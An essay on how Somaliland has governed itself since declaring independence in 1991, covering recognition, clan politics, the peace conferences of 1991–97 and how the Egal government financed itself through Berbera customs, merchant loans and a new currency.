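# How Somaliland has governed itself since 1991 without broad recognition or a strong patron

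## Somaliland, its claim to statehood and what non-recognition denies it

Somaliland is a self-governing territory in the Horn of Africa, on the southern shore of the Gulf of Aden. It borders Djibouti, Ethiopia and Puntland, a region of Somalia. Its capital is Hargeisa and its main port is Berbera. It declared independence from Somalia on 18 May 1991 and has since established its own government, army and currency. For nearly all of that time it has lacked recognition, which is one state's formal acceptance that another entity is a state. Recognition opens the way to treaties, loans and membership of international bodies.

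Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025 (Majumdar, *Israel becomes first nation to recognize Somaliland*, 2025), and in December 2026 it was still the only UN member to have done so. Somalia claims the territory, and the African Union backs that claim. In November 2026 the United States reaffirmed its recognition of Somalia's sovereignty over Somaliland, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia's Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

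### The clans and where they live

Somalis share a language, a religion and, by tradition, a common ancestry, but before colonial rule they had no common government, and political loyalty followed kinship. *Somaliland* (Bradbury 1997) describes six "clan families", each a confederation of clans that trace their descent through the male line. A clan family is too large to act as one body, so smaller groups within it do most of the bargaining and fighting.

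| Group | Clan family | Main area |
|---|---|---|
| Isaaq | A clan family in its own right | The centre, including Hargeisa, Berbera and Burao |
| Gadabursi | Dir | The west, around Borama |
| Issa | Dir | The north-west, towards Djibouti |
| Dhulbahante | Darod (Harti branch) | The south-east, around Las Anod in Sool region |
| Warsangeli | Darod (Harti branch) | The north-east, in eastern Sanaag region |

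British government figures from 1961 put the Isaaq at 66 per cent of the population, the Darod clans at 19 per cent and the Dir clans at 15 per cent. The International Crisis Group (2006), a conflict-research organisation, still relied on those figures in *Somaliland: Time for African Union Leadership*, because nobody had taken a proper census since. The Isaaq are the main base of support for independence. Many Dhulbahante and Warsangeli, who share their Harti descent with the largest clan of neighbouring Puntland, reject independence.

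### From protectorate to declaration

Britain had kept a garrison at Aden, across the gulf from the Somali coast, since 1839 to protect its trade with India. In the 1880s it signed protection treaties with clans on that coast and proclaimed a protectorate. Its treaties with France in 1888, Italy in 1894 and Ethiopia in 1897 set the borders that Somaliland claims today. Italy took the larger Somali territory to the east and south, with Mogadishu as its capital.

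By early 1960 the Italian-run territory was due to become independent on 1 July. In April the CIA's *Daily Brief* (1960) reported that Britain might free its own protectorate shortly before then, so that a formally sovereign state could negotiate a union. On 3 June a member of the British parliament asked what help Somaliland would get during the "hiatus" between independence and union (Hansard, 1960). The gap was therefore planned and expected to be short. The State of Somaliland became independent on 26 June 1960 and five days later joined the former Italian territory in the Somali Republic.

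The union was popular at first. Many northerners saw it as a step towards one state for all Somalis, including those in Ethiopia, Kenya and Djibouti, and they attached few conditions to it. The south kept the capital, two-thirds of the seats in parliament and the posts of president and prime minister. Many northerners boycotted the June 1961 referendum on the new constitution, and most of those who voted rejected it. Somaliland's mission in the United States puts turnout in the north below 17 per cent. Northern officers attempted a coup that December and failed.

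General Mohamed Siad Barre seized power in Mogadishu in October 1969. His government invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to take the Somali-inhabited Ogaden and lost the war within a year. It then sought support from Barre's own clan family, the Darod, and from some 250,000 refugees who had settled in largely Isaaq areas of the north. Most of the refugees were from the Ogadeni, a Darod clan. Discrimination against the Isaaq became systematic. Isaaq exiles founded the Somali National Movement (SNM) in London in 1981, and the army responded to its raids by arresting, torturing and killing civilians.

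Full-scale war began in May 1988, when the SNM attacked Burao and Hargeisa. Barre's forces shelled and bombed both cities, partly with jets flying from Hargeisa's own airport, and carried out mass executions of Isaaq civilians. Crisis Group estimated that the campaign killed more than 50,000 people, drove over half a million into Ethiopia and uprooted a similar number inside the country. Other estimates of the death toll reach 200,000. The campaign left about 90 per cent of Hargeisa and 70 per cent of Burao in ruins. The SNM also committed abuses, on a far smaller scale. An investigator for the US State Department held it responsible for about 400 deaths, some of them in attacks on refugee camps.

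During the war, the SNM presented itself as a national movement, did not seek independence, and discussed a federal Somalia with its southern allies. Barre fell in January 1991, and a southern faction announced a new national government without consulting the SNM. In May the SNM's leaders met the elders of the northern clans at Burao to make peace and agree on an interim administration. Crowds rallied against Mogadishu's new rulers, and on 18 May the SNM declared independence within the borders of the old protectorate. Whether the non-Isaaq elders agreed freely is still disputed. Supporters of Somali unity argue that these elders agreed because they feared what the SNM, which had just won the war, might do next.

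### De facto states and their patrons

Political scientists call a place like Somaliland a de facto state, meaning one that governs a territory and a population and seeks independence but has little or no recognition. The recognised state that claims the territory, here Somalia, is called the parent state. Several of the longest-lived de facto states also have a patron, an outside state whose support sustains them. Turkey supports Northern Cyprus, and Russia supports Transnistria, a strip of land inside Moldova.

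Whether a territory has a patron depends on who pays its budget, guards its border and gives it diplomatic protection. Turkey largely does all three for Northern Cyprus. Somaliland's government has had to find its own money. Phillips (2013), in *Political Settlements and State Formation*, explains that Somaliland's unrecognised status made it broadly ineligible for official grants and loans, so it drew on its own population and on Somalilanders abroad. Its own forces guard its borders. The large United Nations force that intervened in Somalia in the early 1990s accepted Somaliland's refusal to admit foreign troops.

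Somaliland had little or no diplomatic protection before December 2025. Israel's recognition changes that somewhat, though Israel has no veto on the UN Security Council. Foreign aid doesn't show whether Somaliland has a strong patron. Donors have run projects there for decades, but paying for wells or clinics is different from funding the government's payroll or promising to defend it.

### What non-recognition costs

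The plainest loss is access to international loans, because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund lend to member states, and the member is Somalia. Non-recognition also obstructs direct aid from other governments. Crisis Group found in 2006 that the European Commission, the UN and other donors had larger programmes in Somaliland than elsewhere in Somalia and had signed agreements with Somaliland's authorities, yet the government could get neither international loans nor direct bilateral assistance. Meanwhile, Somalia's new transitional government was gaining influence over how donors spent their money, including in Somaliland, which it did not control.

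Private businesses are wary for related reasons. Insurers and banks hesitated to enter a place that was legally part of a failed state and inside a designated war zone. Foreign banks that handle payments for other banks want those banks to be licensed by a regulator that other governments recognise, and few governments recognise Somaliland's. Livestock exporters face a similar problem. Importing governments want health certificates from an authority they accept, and the lack of recognised controls has held back the trade.

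Non-recognition complicates travel to and from Somaliland. Its government issues passports, but border officers in countries that do not recognise it have no duty to accept them, so holders depend on informal tolerance where it exists. In 2026 the US State Department told Congress that American officials travelling to Somaliland must follow the security rules for the rest of Somalia, which means using non-commercial aircraft and taking other expensive precautions. Somaliland Chronicle's *What the State Department's Somaliland Assessment Actually Says* (2026), from an outlet that favours independence, treats this as a self-imposed obstacle to contact. That seems fair, since Washington could write separate travel rules for Somaliland without recognising it.

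Somalia also holds seats at the UN, the African Union and the Arab League, and can use them to argue against Somaliland, which has no seat from which to reply. Other governments have still asked Somaliland to behave like a state when it suited them. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden refused asylum to Somalilanders and sent them back on the grounds that Somaliland was safe.

Recognition would not remove all of these disadvantages. Some are strictly legal, such as exclusion from the World Bank, and recognition by one friendly government would not end them because admission requires the votes of existing members. Others, such as high insurance premiums, depend on how dangerous outsiders think the region is. Recognition also does not create a working government. In 2006, Somalia's transitional government was widely recognized but controlled little of the country.

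### The legal argument

Somaliland's governments say that it did not secede but took back its sovereignty after the failure of a union that two sovereign states had formed in 1960. They also say the union was never properly made. The two parliaments approved different Acts of Union, and the new National Assembly passed a single act only in January 1961, with retrospective effect. Some legal scholars think this falls short of the standards for a valid treaty in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But that convention dates from 1969 and does not apply to earlier agreements. The years that northern politicians spent in the joint parliament and cabinet after the union also weaken the argument that it was invalid.

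Alemnow, writing in a law journal after Israel's decision, treats the recognitions of 1960 as a foundation of the claim, though their number is uncertain. Phillips gives 34 UN members. The usual figure is 35, but Crisis Group could find no precise record in the UN archives, and the war had destroyed Somaliland's own files. *The recognition of Somaliland*, a brief for the territory's cause that reached the Danish parliament in 2016–17, counts 35 congratulatory telegrams, which are not the same as recognitions. The United States sent congratulations but withheld formal recognition because the country's independence was to be so short, according to a government memorandum of 13 July 1960 quoted by Somaliland Chronicle. About 35 governments sent greetings, but nobody has shown how many of them formally recognised the new state. The claim does not depend on these recognitions, because Somaliland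 became independent when Britain, which held the territory, lawfully gave it up.

There is also an argument from present facts. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states whose definition lawyers now use widely, lists four marks of a state:

- a permanent population;
- a defined territory;
- a government;
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

Crisis Group judged in 2006 that Somaliland measured up well against all four criteria for statehood, and that Somalia in many respects did not. Somaliland's claim was weakest in the east, where its government had little authority, although a border dispute does not by itself disqualify a state.

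Whether meeting the criteria for statehood makes Somaliland a state depends on one's view of recognition. On the "declaratory" view, an entity that meets the criteria is already a state, and recognition only acknowledges it. On the "constitutive" view, recognition is part of what makes a state. Governments mostly act as if the constitutive view were true, and Somaliland's difficulties with lenders and insurers are good evidence for it.

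The case against recognising Somaliland begins with a pledge that members of the Organisation of African Unity made in Cairo in 1964 to respect the borders each country had at independence. Colonial borders divided peoples almost everywhere in Africa, and leaders feared that changing one border would lead to dozens more changes. The African Union, which replaced the organisation in 2002, put the same principle in Article 4 of its founding act. Somalia now relies on this principle in its claim to Somaliland, although Mahmoud (2023) names it and Morocco as the two states that contested their inherited borders.

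Somalia and Somaliland both appeal to the borders of 1960, but on different dates. *Somalia-US Relations*, from Somalia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the United States as recognising Somalia "within its 1960 borders", meaning those of the united country on 1 July. Somaliland appeals to its borders of 26 June, when it became independent separately. Article 4 refers to borders on the achievement of independence, and an internal African Union document that Crisis Group obtained concluded that a strict reading of the article favoured Somaliland. Unionists can reply that Somalia joined the Organisation of African Unity in 1963 as a united country.

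The harder obstacle is Somalia's consent. Other African unions have broken up, such as the one between Senegal and Gambia in 1989, and Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993, but in each case the other party agreed. South Sudan also became independent in 2011 after a settlement with the Sudanese government. Somalia had no government that could consent between 1991 and 2000, and every government since has refused. International law does not strictly require the parent state's consent, but it also does not oblige other countries to recognise a state that lacks it. The United States and other Western governments have usually said that they would follow the African Union's lead.

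The African Union once sent a team to examine Somaliland's case. The team, led by Patrick Mazimhaka, deputy chairperson of the African Union Commission, visited Hargeisa, Berbera, Sheikh, Burao and Borama from 30 April to 4 May 2005. Its summary report, *AU Fact-Finding Mission to Somaliland (30 April to 4 May 2005)*, called the search for recognition "historically unique and self-justified in African political history", denied that it would open a Pandora's box, and urged the Union to find a "special method" of dealing with it. The report also said that non-recognition "ties the hands" of Somaliland's authorities and people in their dealings with the outside world.

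The report is more a political opening than a legal finding. In three working days, the team heard the same demand for independence at every stop, but it did not stop in Sool or Sanaag, where it would probably have heard other views. The team also wrote that the union "was never ratified", which overlooks the act of January 1961.

Somaliland's president, Dahir Rayale Kahin, applied for membership of the African Union in December 2005. Admission needs only a simple majority of member states, but the Union has never ruled on the application. When Israel recognised Somaliland twenty years later, the Union condemned the decision and warned of "a dangerous precedent", although its own mission had told it to set that fear aside.

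## How clan conferences ended the fighting and produced a government, 1991 to 1997

The government that the SNM formed at Burao in 1991 had no civil service, no united army and very little money. Within a year, parts of the SNM were fighting each other, and Somaliland went through two rounds of civil war before its institutions settled in 1997. Conferences of clan elders ended much of the fighting. *Peace in Somaliland* (Ali, Mohammed and Walls) counts 39 peace meetings between February 1990 and February 1997. Four covered the whole territory, one covered all of Sanaag region, and the other 34 dealt with quarrels between particular clans.

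### Xeer, compensation and mediation

The conferences drew on xeer, Somali customary law. Xeer consists of mostly unwritten agreements between descent groups on matters such as grazing, water and violent crime. It mixes precedent with Islamic law, and elders add rules when something unforeseen happens.

Under xeer, a Somali man belongs by descent to a group whose members pay and receive blood compensation (*diya* in Arabic, *mag* in Somali) together. If he kills someone from another group, his whole group owes compensation to the victim's group. The head of his group, the *'aaqil*, works out with other elders how much it will pay and when. This system gives a violent man's relatives a reason to restrain him and offers the victim's relatives an alternative to revenge. It is harder to apply after a war, when there may be too many deaths to count or compensate.

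Elders are usually the first to step into a dispute. They may negotiate directly, or both sides may accept an *ergo*, a delegation of mediators from outside the quarrel. If that fails, a kind of jury can give a verdict, which both sides are expected by custom to accept. The parties must regard the mediators as independent and the meeting place as neutral. Even the most senior elders, who hold titles such as *suldaan* or *garaad*, must persuade people because they cannot command them. Any adult man can take part in the debate. Custom excludes women from the formal talks, although they raised much of the money for the conferences.

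The word *guurti* originally meant any group of elders who gathered to settle a particular problem. Balthasar (2012), in *State-Making in Somalia and Somaliland*, traces the permanent council to the mid-1980s, when the SNM's young officers, who had grown up in towns and knew little about clan affairs, needed elders' help to raise money and recruits. After the bombing of 1988, elders also distributed food and settled disputes in the refugee camps. The SNM's council of Isaaq elders later became the core of the national Guurti.

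### Burao, 1991

Peacemaking in the north began before Siad Barre fell. In February 1990 Garaad Abdiqani, the senior leader of the Dhulbahante, opened talks with neighbouring Isaaq clans about looted livestock and shared grazing. Most of his clan had sided with Barre. That September, SNM leaders agreed with him to hold individuals, not whole clans, responsible for the regime's crimes.

The SNM mostly kept to this policy after it won. When its delegates met the Dhulbahante at the village of Oog in February 1991, they left their weapons outside and ate with men they had been fighting for almost ten years. In the west, SNM forces pursued government troops into Gadabursi territory and captured Borama, but withdrew after a day so that talks could start. Later that month, the northern clans met at Berbera and confirmed a general ceasefire. The SNM tried and executed some captured officers on the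 spot for war crimes and gave most of the others safe passage home.

The Burao conference lasted from 27 April to 4 June. The elders met first, under a tree. The Dhulbahante, Warsangeli and Gadabursi each sent ten representatives, while the SNM's council of elders represented the Isaaq and had a slight majority. The Issa, who were allied with the SNM, took part through its delegation. The elders' decisions then went to the SNM's Central Committee, which had the final say. Local people contributed sheep and camels, emigrants sent money, and each clan paid its delegates' expenses.

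The elders recommended that the north "proceed separately" from the south, adopt Islamic law, share government posts fairly among the clans and send a peace committee to Sanaag. The Central Committee changed the first recommendation to a return to the legal status of 26 June 1960, which made it a claim to full independence. Most of the SNM's leaders had not wanted this, but the crowd outside did, and many in it were armed. Balthasar adds that the leaders also had a self-interested motive, because their main southern ally had lost the contest for the presidency in Mogadishu and they had little prospect of high office there.

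One Warsangeli delegate said that his clan had gone along with every major Isaaq decision since the nineteenth century, including the union of 1960, and would accept this one too. He added that it would never agree if the Isaaq later decided to rejoin Somalia. The audience laughed and applauded. His speech suggests that at least some non-Isaaq delegates thought the Isaaq had already made the decision.

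The Central Committee made the SNM's chairman, Abdirahman Ahmed Ali "Tuur", president for two years. It then turned itself into a parliament, with extra seats for the other clans.

### The wars of 1992

The wars that followed were mostly between Isaaq groups. Tuur came from the Habar Yunis, who together with the smaller Idagalle form the Garhajis. The other large Isaaq clans are the Habar Je'lo and the Habar Awal. The Habar Awal include the Esa Musa, the dominant group in Berbera, and the Sa'ad Musa.

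Tuur wanted to merge the clan militias into a national army. His defence minister, Mohamed Kahin of the Habar Je'lo, wanted the militia commanders' agreement first, and Tuur dismissed him. Meanwhile, thousands of young fighters had no work, and many felt they had received too few of the captured weapons. In January 1992 Habar Yunis and Habar Je'lo militias fought in Burao for a week. Balthasar puts the death toll at about 300. Mediators from the Dhulbahante, the Gadabursi and the elders' council in Hargeisa stopped the fighting.

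The next war was about Berbera, whose port duties were the government's main income. A colonel known as Degaweyne moved to bring the port under Esa Musa control. Tuur ordered Sa'ad Musa units to stop him, but they would not fight fellow Habar Awal. He then sent Habar Yunis troops, which the Habar Awal saw as an invasion. Degaweyne pulled back at first. In August, after the murder of a Habar Yunis *suldaan* had divided that clan, he took the port and drove government forces much of the way back to Hargeisa. Without the duties, the government could not pay its forces, and its soldiers stole aid agencies' vehicles to mount guns on them. Balthasar cites reports of about 1,000 casualties from the year's fighting.

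Government and opposition delegates agreed in the autumn that the state should control Berbera's port, airport and fuel depots. The Esa Musa refused, arguing that it was unfair for them to give up public facilities while other clans kept theirs. They were thinking particularly of Hargeisa airport, which the Idagalle held. Gadabursi elders took up this objection and proposed that every clan hand over its ports and airports, and both sides accepted.

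Compensation was harder to settle. The elders followed the methods of customary mediation, but they asked both sides to waive the payment that usually completes a settlement. They said the war had killed so many people and destroyed so much property that nobody could calculate what was owed. The Esa Musa refused at first and agreed only after discussing it among themselves for several days. The two sides then agreed to return seized property that was still undamaged.

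In October Tuur's government also agreed to admit a few hundred UN troops. Some Somalilanders believed it hoped for recognition in return. The troops never arrived, because the UN envoy who had arranged the deployment resigned and the clans were already making peace.

### Sheikh, October and November 1992

The Sheikh conference was meant to turn this ceasefire into general rules. All the northern clans sent delegates, though the Habar Yunis came only after a last-minute appeal from the Habar Je'lo, whom they had fought in January. Women did much of the fundraising and provided the delegates with supplies. When the organisers refused to admit one group of women, its members placed microphones in the hall and listened from outside. They said they would try to stop the delegates leaving until the main issues were settled. They also opposed the UN deployment and promised to sew uniforms for a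 police force if the delegates created one.

The delegates agreed to send militias back to their own areas, clear the roads and exchange prisoners. They also adopted a principle that elders had sometimes used: "either you have your land or you have your people". This made each clan responsible for whatever happened in its territory, whoever did it. Victims of a roadside robbery would know which elders to approach, and those elders would have a reason to control the gunmen on their roads.

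The prisoner exchange nearly failed when a Habar Yunis man with a grievance against his own clan seized the prisoners the Esa Musa were sending to Burao. The Gadabursi mediators refused to leave Burao until his clan placated him and the exchange went ahead.

The Sheikh conference also brought the clans' councils together as a national Guurti. The SNM's Central Committee had not managed to meet all year. In early November its chairman and Tuur asked the elders to mediate between government and opposition and decide what should happen next. Balthasar thinks Tuur engineered this because he expected the elders to be more likely than his divided movement to give him a second term, but they did not give him one.

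### Borama, 1993

The national conference at Borama was due to open on 24 January 1993. *When less was more* (Phillips 2016) quotes an account in which the elders declared it open a month late, with almost no preparation, and devoted the first week to reciting the Koran while they made arrangements. The conference lasted until May. Estimates of attendance range from 500 to 2,000 people, many of whom the Gadabursi, as hosts, had to feed and house.

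Somalilanders at home and abroad paid for most of the conference, and foreign funding was small. Phillips puts it at around $100,000, from one Swedish and one American donor. Ali and colleagues report $70,000 from the Life and Peace Institute, a Swedish organisation, and one participant's memory of $50,000 from Norway, as well as gifts of food. Local donors sometimes had a stake in the outcome. Omar Arteh, a former prime minister of Somalia, made a substantial contribution and then ran for president.

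The conference had 150 voting delegates, whom it divided by clan:

| Group | Votes at Borama | Share of votes | Estimated share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaaq clans | 90 | 60% | 66% |
| Dhulbahante and Warsangeli | 34 | 23% | 19% |
| Gadabursi and Issa | 26 | 17% | 15% |

The Isaaq had started with 95 votes. When the Issa and the Warsangeli complained that their shares were too small, the Habar Awal gave up three votes and the Garhajis two. This way of dividing seats became known as the beel system, from a Somali word for a clan or community. Each clan received a fixed number of seats and chose who filled them. The small Gabooye caste and other minorities had no votes. Seventeen women attended as a recognised delegation.

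"Voting is fighting; let's opt for consensus," said Abdi Waraabe, one of the elders. Most of the bargaining took place outside the hall, in evening debates and over qaad, a mild stimulant leaf. By the time an issue came to a formal session, the delegates usually knew how much support each position had and could ratify a compromise. If they hadn't reached one, the chairman set a deadline or pleaded illness so that the talks could continue.

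The delegates produced two charters. The Peace Charter built on the rules from Sheikh. Clans promised not to attack each other. They would disband their militias, treat the weapons as government property and keep guns out of towns and public gatherings. Each clan would set up a police force that would later join a national one. Local elders would hear disputes first, and appeals would go to higher councils and finally to the Guurti's executive committee.

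The National Charter served as an interim constitution. Some delegates wanted five presidents in rotation, and the Gadabursi and Dhulbahante wanted a strong prime minister. Tuur's supporters and his main opponents both wanted a powerful president, since each side hoped to win the post. The Gadabursi broke the deadlock by changing sides in return for a promise that their candidate would get the vice-presidency. The charter then created an executive president, an independent judiciary and a parliament with two houses of 75 members each. The upper house was the Guurti, which had been a wartime committee of elders.

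The presidency was decided by vote rather than by consensus. Mohamed Ibrahim Egal, a Habar Awal politician who had been Somalia's prime minister in the 1960s, won 99 of the 150 votes. Balthasar describes this as a contest between elites that the elders did not control. Egal had the support of wealthy Habar Awal businessmen and of a group of SNM officers known as Calan Cas ("red flag"), who thought he would be easy to manipulate. Ali and colleagues say the Habar Je'lo had already decided it was the Habar Awal's "turn". Both accounts could be right, because elites could still have contested which Habar Awal politician would take the clan's turn.

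### Disarming the militias

In 1993 the government estimated that clans had 50,000 armed militiamen. After the Borama conference, about 6,000 gave up their weapons and went to a camp at Mandheera to train for a future army and police force, and clans handed over arms at a ceremony in Hargeisa's stadium. Egal's vice-president, Abdirahman Aw Ali, later estimated that militias across about 70 per cent of Somaliland had disarmed voluntarily.

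People were tired of fighting, and traders wanted safe roads. Egal could also offer jobs, because he had borrowed from merchants to pay for demobilisation. By 1995 he had an army of about 5,000, mostly former militiamen. About 10,000 more fighters still had to be demobilised, and new fighting in 1994 had led clans to rearm.

### The Sanaag meetings

Sanaag had its own peace process because two Isaaq clans and two Harti clans lived there side by side and their alliances kept shifting. Ali and colleagues list sixteen meetings between December 1990 and November 1993. Most were between two clans and had modest aims. The Habar Yunis and Warsangeli agreed on a ceasefire and shared grazing at El Qohle. They settled trade rules and boundaries at Yubbe in October 1991. Later meetings dealt with looted property or livestock, or gave each clan responsibility for security in its own area.

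By the summer of 1993, few local quarrels remained that could have wrecked a larger meeting. All the Sanaag clans then gathered at Erigavo from 19 August to 11 November and agreed on a regional peace charter and a statute for local administration. They deliberately kept national politics out of the talks, which allowed clans that disagreed about Somaliland's future to make peace without settling that disagreement.

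Most of the money came from Somalilanders, and women again did much of the fundraising. Many women in Sanaag had been born into one clan and married into another, so they could carry messages across the front lines. Some stood between the fighters, and several were killed.

### The war of 1994–96 and the Hargeisa conference

The Habar Yunis left Borama without the presidency and, in their view, without enough posts to make up for it. At a clan meeting in July 1993 they ended their cooperation with Egal's government, and a second meeting a year later declared the government illegitimate. Tuur went to Mogadishu and publicly backed a united Somalia. The Idagalle did not endorse these declarations, but they still held Hargeisa airport.

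In November 1994 the government tried to take the airport, which the Sheikh and Borama agreements entitled it to do, and fighting broke out around the city. The fighting spread to Burao in March 1995. Large parts of both cities' populations fled. Balthasar cites reports of 2,000 to 4,000 casualties in 1994 and 1995, well above the toll for 1992.

This time the Guurti could not end the war. Garhajis elders negotiated in good faith but could not control their militias. The Guurti had also become a house of parliament, and so was part of one side's government. The Peace Committee for Somaliland, a group of emigrants based in Addis Ababa, tried next. In June 1996 it brought the parties around Hargeisa together at Camp Abokor, where they agreed to keep the peace until a concluding conference in August. That conference never took place. The Camp Abokor meeting had used up the committee's money,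 and Egal, who had at times supported its work, told it to leave the process to the government.

Direct talks ended the fighting in Burao. At Duruqsi in July 1996, the parties agreed on a ceasefire and a representative regional administration. In September the Habar Je'lo invited the Habar Yunis to Beer, near Burao, where they exchanged prisoners and agreed to send a joint delegation to the government's upcoming conference in Hargeisa. They also sent a statement questioning that conference's legitimacy.

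The Hargeisa conference ran from October 1996 to February 1997 and differed from Borama in important ways. The government paid for it. Its 315 delegates included all 150 members of parliament, who had an interest in the outcome. The organisers gave the Habar Yunis more places, included minority clans for the first time and admitted women as observers. The Peace Committee warned that Egal was buying support with public money, which his rivals could not match.

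Egal won another five years as president. The delegates replaced the National Charter with a provisional constitution, which provided for multi-party elections after a referendum. They also appointed a new lower house for five years and a new Guurti for six, though the Guurti's members later stayed past their term. Many people complained of manipulation, but the Garhajis had rejoined the political system and the wars between Isaaq clans were over.

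### Isolation, war or custom

Phillips argues that Somaliland's isolation helped it make peace. Politicians, merchants and militia leaders had no foreign money to fight with and nobody abroad to protect them, so they needed one another. Delegates could see what a conference was costing their hosts, so they had reason not to waste time. No donor demanded an election by a certain date or a particular kind of constitution, so the clans could take five months, miss their deadlines and give elders a house of parliament. Phillips contrasts the $100,000 for the Borama conference with the roughly $4 billion that the United States and the UN spent in the south, where aid agencies' payments for access and protection helped finance the militias.

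The two sums are not directly comparable, because one is foreign support for a single conference and the other is the cost of a huge international operation. The north and south also differed in other ways, many of which Phillips describes, although she calls Somaliland a "natural experiment". The SNM had won its war, while no southern faction had. The north's wealth was mainly in livestock, which is harder to seize than farmland or city property. Somaliland also had a small educated elite whose members knew each other. Of the 50 influential figures whose schooling her team could trace, 25 had attended one secondary school, at Sheikh, which admitted only 50 pupils a year. Isolation probably helped Somaliland, but because of these other differences, a comparison with the south cannot show how much.

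Balthasar rejects the story of grassroots peacemaking as romantic. He argues that state-making depends on one authority getting its rules accepted across a territory, and that Egal did this through patronage and force. In his view, Egal even instigated civil war to strengthen his position, and the war of 1994–96 helped build the state.

His best evidence is the contrast between two presidents, Tuur and Egal, who governed the same clans with active elders and very little foreign aid. Tuur's government fell apart, while Egal's survived a deadlier war. Isolation and custom cannot explain the difference, because they hardly changed. Egal had the support of the Habar Awal and their merchants, which gave him access to Berbera's revenue, and Tuur had lost both. This shows that money and allies mattered, but not that war did. The war of 1992 nearly destroyed the government, and Egal did not defeat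 the Garhajis outright. They came back with more seats, after negotiations that other people had arranged. It's also hard to know whether Egal wanted a war in November 1994 or only the airport.

In her 2013 paper, Phillips argues instead that the rival coalitions learned from the war that no clan could dominate the others. Because no outside power intervened to help any side, they could judge their relative strength and had good reason to settle. In her view, the war produced a balance between clans, whereas Balthasar thinks it helped the government rise above them. The 1997 terms fit Phillips's account better, since the Garhajis got concessions that a defeated side would probably not have received. But Balthasar is right that the presidency came out stronger, and Phillips agrees with him that Egal's deals with merchants were collusive and excluded most people.

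Other writers give most of the credit to customary institutions. Ali and colleagues argue that clan meetings were better at settling these conflicts than clan loyalty was at causing them, and the events of 1992 support this. The Gadabursi could mediate because they were not part of the Isaaq quarrels, and each clan's elders could get their own people to accept the terms. Custom was not enough in the war of 1994–96, when young men with guns ignored the elders. Southern Somalia also had elders and local peace meetings, but northern elders had the advantage that the strongest force in their region, the SNM, wanted peace and had chosen not to take revenge after it won.

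### Order without a monopoly of force

The sociologist Max Weber's common definition of a state is a body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Somaliland's government had no such monopoly in the 1990s. Its army was small, and many clans could still raise a militia. Phillips argues that large-scale violence stopped anyway because Somaliland had a political settlement, a working agreement among powerful groups on who holds office, who profits and how disputes are handled.

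Clans did much of the everyday policing. If a man from one clan robbed a truck on another clan's land, the elders of that land had to answer for it, and they could put pressure on his relatives through the elders of his clan. The government therefore did not need police at every roadblock, but it depended on clans to keep accepting responsibility for their territory and to take larger disputes to the Guurti or a conference before turning to a militia.

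Fear of another war also kept the peace. People had seen fighting empty Hargeisa and Burao twice within a decade, and they could see what was happening in Mogadishu. Clans of roughly equal strength knew that a new war would be destructive and that they might not win it. Phillips suggests that weak state institutions made leaders more careful, because they could not count on the government to contain a fight once it started.

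Under this kind of order, many Somalilanders put up with a small group's control of trade because they thought the alternative was war, and some observers have called them "hostages to peace". The order worked only for groups that expected to gain from staying in. The Garhajis fought the government and then came back for a larger share of it. Clans that rejected independence altogether, as many Dhulbahante and Warsangeli increasingly did, had much less reason to return.

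## How the government raised money from merchants and customs

When Egal became president in May 1993, he had militias to disarm, almost no money and no access to foreign loans. He raised money from Berbera's port duties, loans from a few rich traders and the profits from a new currency. The traders received a lot in return. Researchers disagree about whether this bargain made the government answer to its people or handed the economy to a small group.

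### Berbera's customs

Customs duties need much less administration than an income tax. Herders and small traders keep few records of what they earn, but a handful of officials at a port can hold a cargo until its owner pays. Most of the food and consumer goods that Somalis use come from abroad, so there is plenty to tax. *Trade, taxes and tensions in the Somali borderlands* (Hagmann 2021) describes taxes on cross-border trade as the main income of Somali administrations generally. In the 1990s, militias elsewhere in Somalia took protection money from traders, and governments rarely regulated trade. Somaliland was an exception, taxing Berbera's imports and exports from early on.

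Egal had a better claim than Tuur to the loyalty of Berbera's people because he came from the Habar Awal and, according to Phillips, the Esa Musa. His government gained control of the port authority in 1993. Part of the port's income then went directly to the president's office, giving Egal about $10–15 million a year to spend as he chose.

Egal also put a tariff on imported qaad, which raised government revenue by about another 10 per cent. Most of the qaad entered through a town that friendly Habar Awal militias controlled. Egal disliked depending on clan leaders for this money, so he reshuffled the men in charge of the customs checkpoints to weaken the leaders' control over the revenue collected in their areas.

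### The merchants' loan

Port duties came in gradually, and Egal needed cash at once, so he borrowed from a group of Isaaq traders, most of whom worked from Djibouti. A finance ministry official who had held the same post at the time listed eight lenders for Phillips, six of them Habar Awal, and put the total at about $6 million. Other accounts mention ten lenders and sums between $3 million and $7 million.

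One of them, Ibrahim Abdi Kahin, known as Ibrahim Dheere, supplied about 70 per cent of the money. He also began paying to insure the large ships that brought basic foods to Berbera, because nobody else would. Most of the others imported rice, tea, tyres or building materials. Abdi Awad Ali, of the Habar Je'lo, imported food and exported livestock.

None of the lenders seems to have known Egal personally, but they knew his family because his father had been a successful and respected property developer. Egal owned enough land to guarantee some of the debt himself. The lenders also had commercial reasons to lend, since war made it dangerous to return to Mogadishu's markets, and the first merchants to establish themselves in the peaceful, barely regulated north could expect large profits.

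In return, the lenders expected favourable treatment in taxation and currency dealing, and Phillips says that Egal repaid them lavishly with public money. Elder (2021) argues more starkly in *Somaliland's authoritarian turn* that Djibouti's big businessmen and the banks linked to them used credit to buy the freedom to operate in the economy without restrictions or taxes.

Tax relief is a convenient way for a government without cash to pay its creditors. If it excuses an importer from $100,000 in duty, it has paid him $100,000 without taking anything out of the treasury. The importer gains more if his competitors still pay the duty, because he can undercut them. The government loses future revenue, and the public may never notice because the payment appears in no budget.

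Elder's phrase "without taxation" is hard to take literally for the whole period. Customs were the government's main income and the lenders were among the largest importers, so it is hard to see where the port's millions in revenue came from if the lenders paid nothing. They probably paid duty on favourable terms and almost no tax on their profits, which would fit both Phillips's account and Elder's evidence about company taxes in later years.

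### The new currency

In 1994 Egal borrowed another $1.4 million to print a new currency, the Somaliland shilling, in London. Ibrahim Dheere provided contacts there and in Djibouti to arrange the printing and the transfer of funds. The government introduced the notes that September, and the old Somali shilling stopped being legal tender in Somaliland in January 1995.

Governments profit from issuing money because a banknote buys far more than it costs to print. Egal found a second source of profit in the old Somali shilling notes he recalled. A government replacing its currency would normally destroy the old notes, but the shilling was still the currency of the rest of Somalia. Egal sold the notes to his lenders at a discount for foreign currency, and the lenders moved them to places where people still accepted them.

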